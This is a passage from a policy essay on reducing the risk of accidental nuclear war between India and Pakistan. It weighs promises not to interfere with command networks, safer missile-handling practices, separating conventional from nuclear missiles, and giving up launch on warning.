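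The 1988 agreement, under which India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear facilities they promise not to attack, is the natural precedent, but it would be difficult to copy. Reactors have fixed locations, whereas a command network shares cables, satellites and software with conventional forces. A list detailed enough to protect every part of the network would also identify targets for an attack. India and Pakistan could instead promise not to interfere with each other's ability to detect a missile or to order forces not to fire. This promise would reveal nothing about the networks, but it would be vague.

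Verification is the weakest point of this measure. Spying on a network often requires the same access as disabling it, so a government that discovers an intruder cannot tell which was intended. A third party could also break in and make India or Pakistan appear responsible. Still, the two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities for more than three decades, although neither can be certain that the other's list is complete. A promise can be useful even if some violations would go undetected, because it gives a government that finds malicious code a recognised subject to raise on the hotline.

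A promise not to disable an adversary's communications would probably fail in Korea, because the United States and South Korea would want to disable the North's early in a war. They would be reluctant to make the promise because North Korea would gain much from it. They might still decide privately to spare whatever communications Kim Jong Un would use to cancel a strike.

### Safer habits, shared or not

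The easiest measures to adopt concern how crews handle missiles. The Indian missile followed the trajectory it would have taken in a conflict, according to Indian defence sources, and the Federation of American Scientists infers that it may have had its wartime route loaded but no final target. CASS recommends reporting accidental launches quickly and removing the coordinates of enemy targets from any missile that crews use for inspection, training or exercises.

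Some nuclear-armed states already aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. A missile launched by mistake goes wherever it was last aimed, so it would land in the ocean. Arms control experts often discount this practice because a crew can restore the real targets quickly and outsiders can't check where the missiles are aimed, but neither problem matters in an accidental launch. India and Pakistan could each benefit from the practice without trusting the other.

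Sharing safety practices could extend to software. Engineers could compare how they test a detector on unfamiliar scenes, or how they train officers with artificial false alarms, without discussing any particular radar. Even such general information could help a country with few recordings and little experience. Su and colleagues recommend principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards.

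Militaries will resist sharing details of their safeguards because an enemy who knows how a safeguard works may learn how to defeat it. They also know that admitting an accident can be used against them. Pakistani officials publicly questioned the safety of Indian weapons after India's accidental missile launch in 2022, which gave India little incentive to disclose more. Retired officers and civilian engineers could discuss safety methods instead of specific incidents, perhaps through a neutral institute. The information would be less detailed, but a rule such as "disconnect the launch circuit before an inspection" is useful without the wiring diagram.

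A more ambitious version would share warning data. Russia and the United States once planned a joint centre where their officers would exchange information about launches as they happened, though South Asian Voices calls the plan moribund. A similar centre could in principle give India and Pakistan the second sensor that each lacks. But neither would rely on data from the country it suspected of attacking, and an attacker could send the centre falsely reassuring data. The centre would be more useful for explaining accidents than for confirming attacks.

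### Keeping nuclear and conventional missiles apart

If a country never put nuclear warheads on certain types of missile, and its enemies believed this, their officers could rule out a nuclear attack when they recognised one of these missiles in flight. This is the only measure here that would let better recognition software reduce the danger from dual-capable missiles.

The Stimson Center reports that India treats its Agni ballistic missiles as purely nuclear and its cruise missiles as conventional, though some analysts now debate whether it is moving towards dual-use missiles. India could commit to its current practice by formally declaring that its BrahMos cruise missile will never carry a nuclear warhead. Pakistan separates the two roles less clearly because its Babur cruise missile probably has both. It could reserve its new rocket force for missile types that have no nuclear version.

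Basing conventional and nuclear missiles separately would be more convincing than a declaration, but more dangerous to the state that accepted it. If conventional missiles have their own bases, an attacker can infer that the other bases hold the nuclear ones and target them. Pakistan and North Korea rely on hiding a small number of launchers, so they have good reason to refuse. Separating missiles by type avoids most of this problem, because a promise that one model is always conventional doesn't reveal where any nuclear missile is.

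An Indian declaration that BrahMos carries only conventional warheads couldn't be verified without inspections that none of these governments would allow. Pakistani analysts already describe the missile as nuclear-capable despite India's position, and would probably continue to. The declaration might not change what a Pakistani officer believed in the first minute of an alert, but it could still matter over the following hour, while his superiors decided whether one explosion on an airfield was the start of a worse attack.

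If both sides become sure that a missile is conventional, they may fire it more readily. That could raise the risk of nuclear war, because most paths to nuclear war in South Asia begin with conventional fighting.

### No early warning at all

The most radical proposal, and one of the oldest, is for India and Pakistan to agree not to install nuclear early warning systems at all. Mian and colleagues, who urged this in 2004, argued that leaders would have no time to deliberate and could only follow a plan made in advance, so a false alarm could start an unintended war.

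A reader objected in a letter to The Hindu that without early warning "we will be taken unawares". The writers whom the letter challenged replied that India would be taken unawares anyway, because any warning would arrive too late for anyone to verify it. They counted about 2,500 false alarms in a typical year from American systems, some set off by things as ordinary as geese.

A ban on large radars could help prevent launch on warning, because a government cannot launch on warning if it cannot detect a missile in flight. The ban would also be fairly easy to verify, unlike a promise about software, because satellites can photograph large radars.

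The proposal that India and Pakistan forgo missile-warning radars is out of date, because India already has them and both countries have shown interest in more missile defence. The same radars guide interceptors against conventional missiles, which both countries fired in 2025, so giving them up would leave cities and air bases more exposed to such attacks. India also needs warning of attacks from China. South Korea would not consider giving up its radars while thousands of shells and missiles are pointed at Seoul.

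The 2022 accident also counts against the proposal, because a radar track can be a good reason not to launch nuclear weapons, even though it is a poor basis for launching them. Pakistan's radar showed a single missile that strayed across Rajasthan's approaches and did not come down near anything of military value. Without the radar, Pakistan's first report would have been of an unexplained explosion 100 km inside the country.

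India, Pakistan and North Korea could keep their radars but give up launch on warning. Each government would promise not to use nuclear weapons in response to an alarm alone, and to wait until a nuclear weapon had exploded. They could still use their sensors to guide interceptors, alert leaders to take shelter and help investigators afterwards. Nobody could verify such a promise, and a leader who feared a decapitation strike might break it. Storing warheads away from missiles would make the promise harder to break on impulse, as long as they were kept apart.

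India could promise never to launch nuclear weapons in response to a radar track, and this would require almost no change to its no-first-use doctrine. Pakistan could make the same promise and still keep the option of using nuclear weapons first against an invasion.
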